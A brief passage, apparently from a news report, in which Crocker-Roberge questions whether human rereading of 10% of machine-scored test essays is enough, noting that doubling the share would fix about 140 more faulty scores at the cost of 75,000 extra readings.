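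Crocker-Roberge suggested that having people read 10% of essays may not be enough for such high-stakes tests. Doubling the share would have corrected about 140 more of the faulty scores but required 75,000 extra readings, more than 500 per corrected score.
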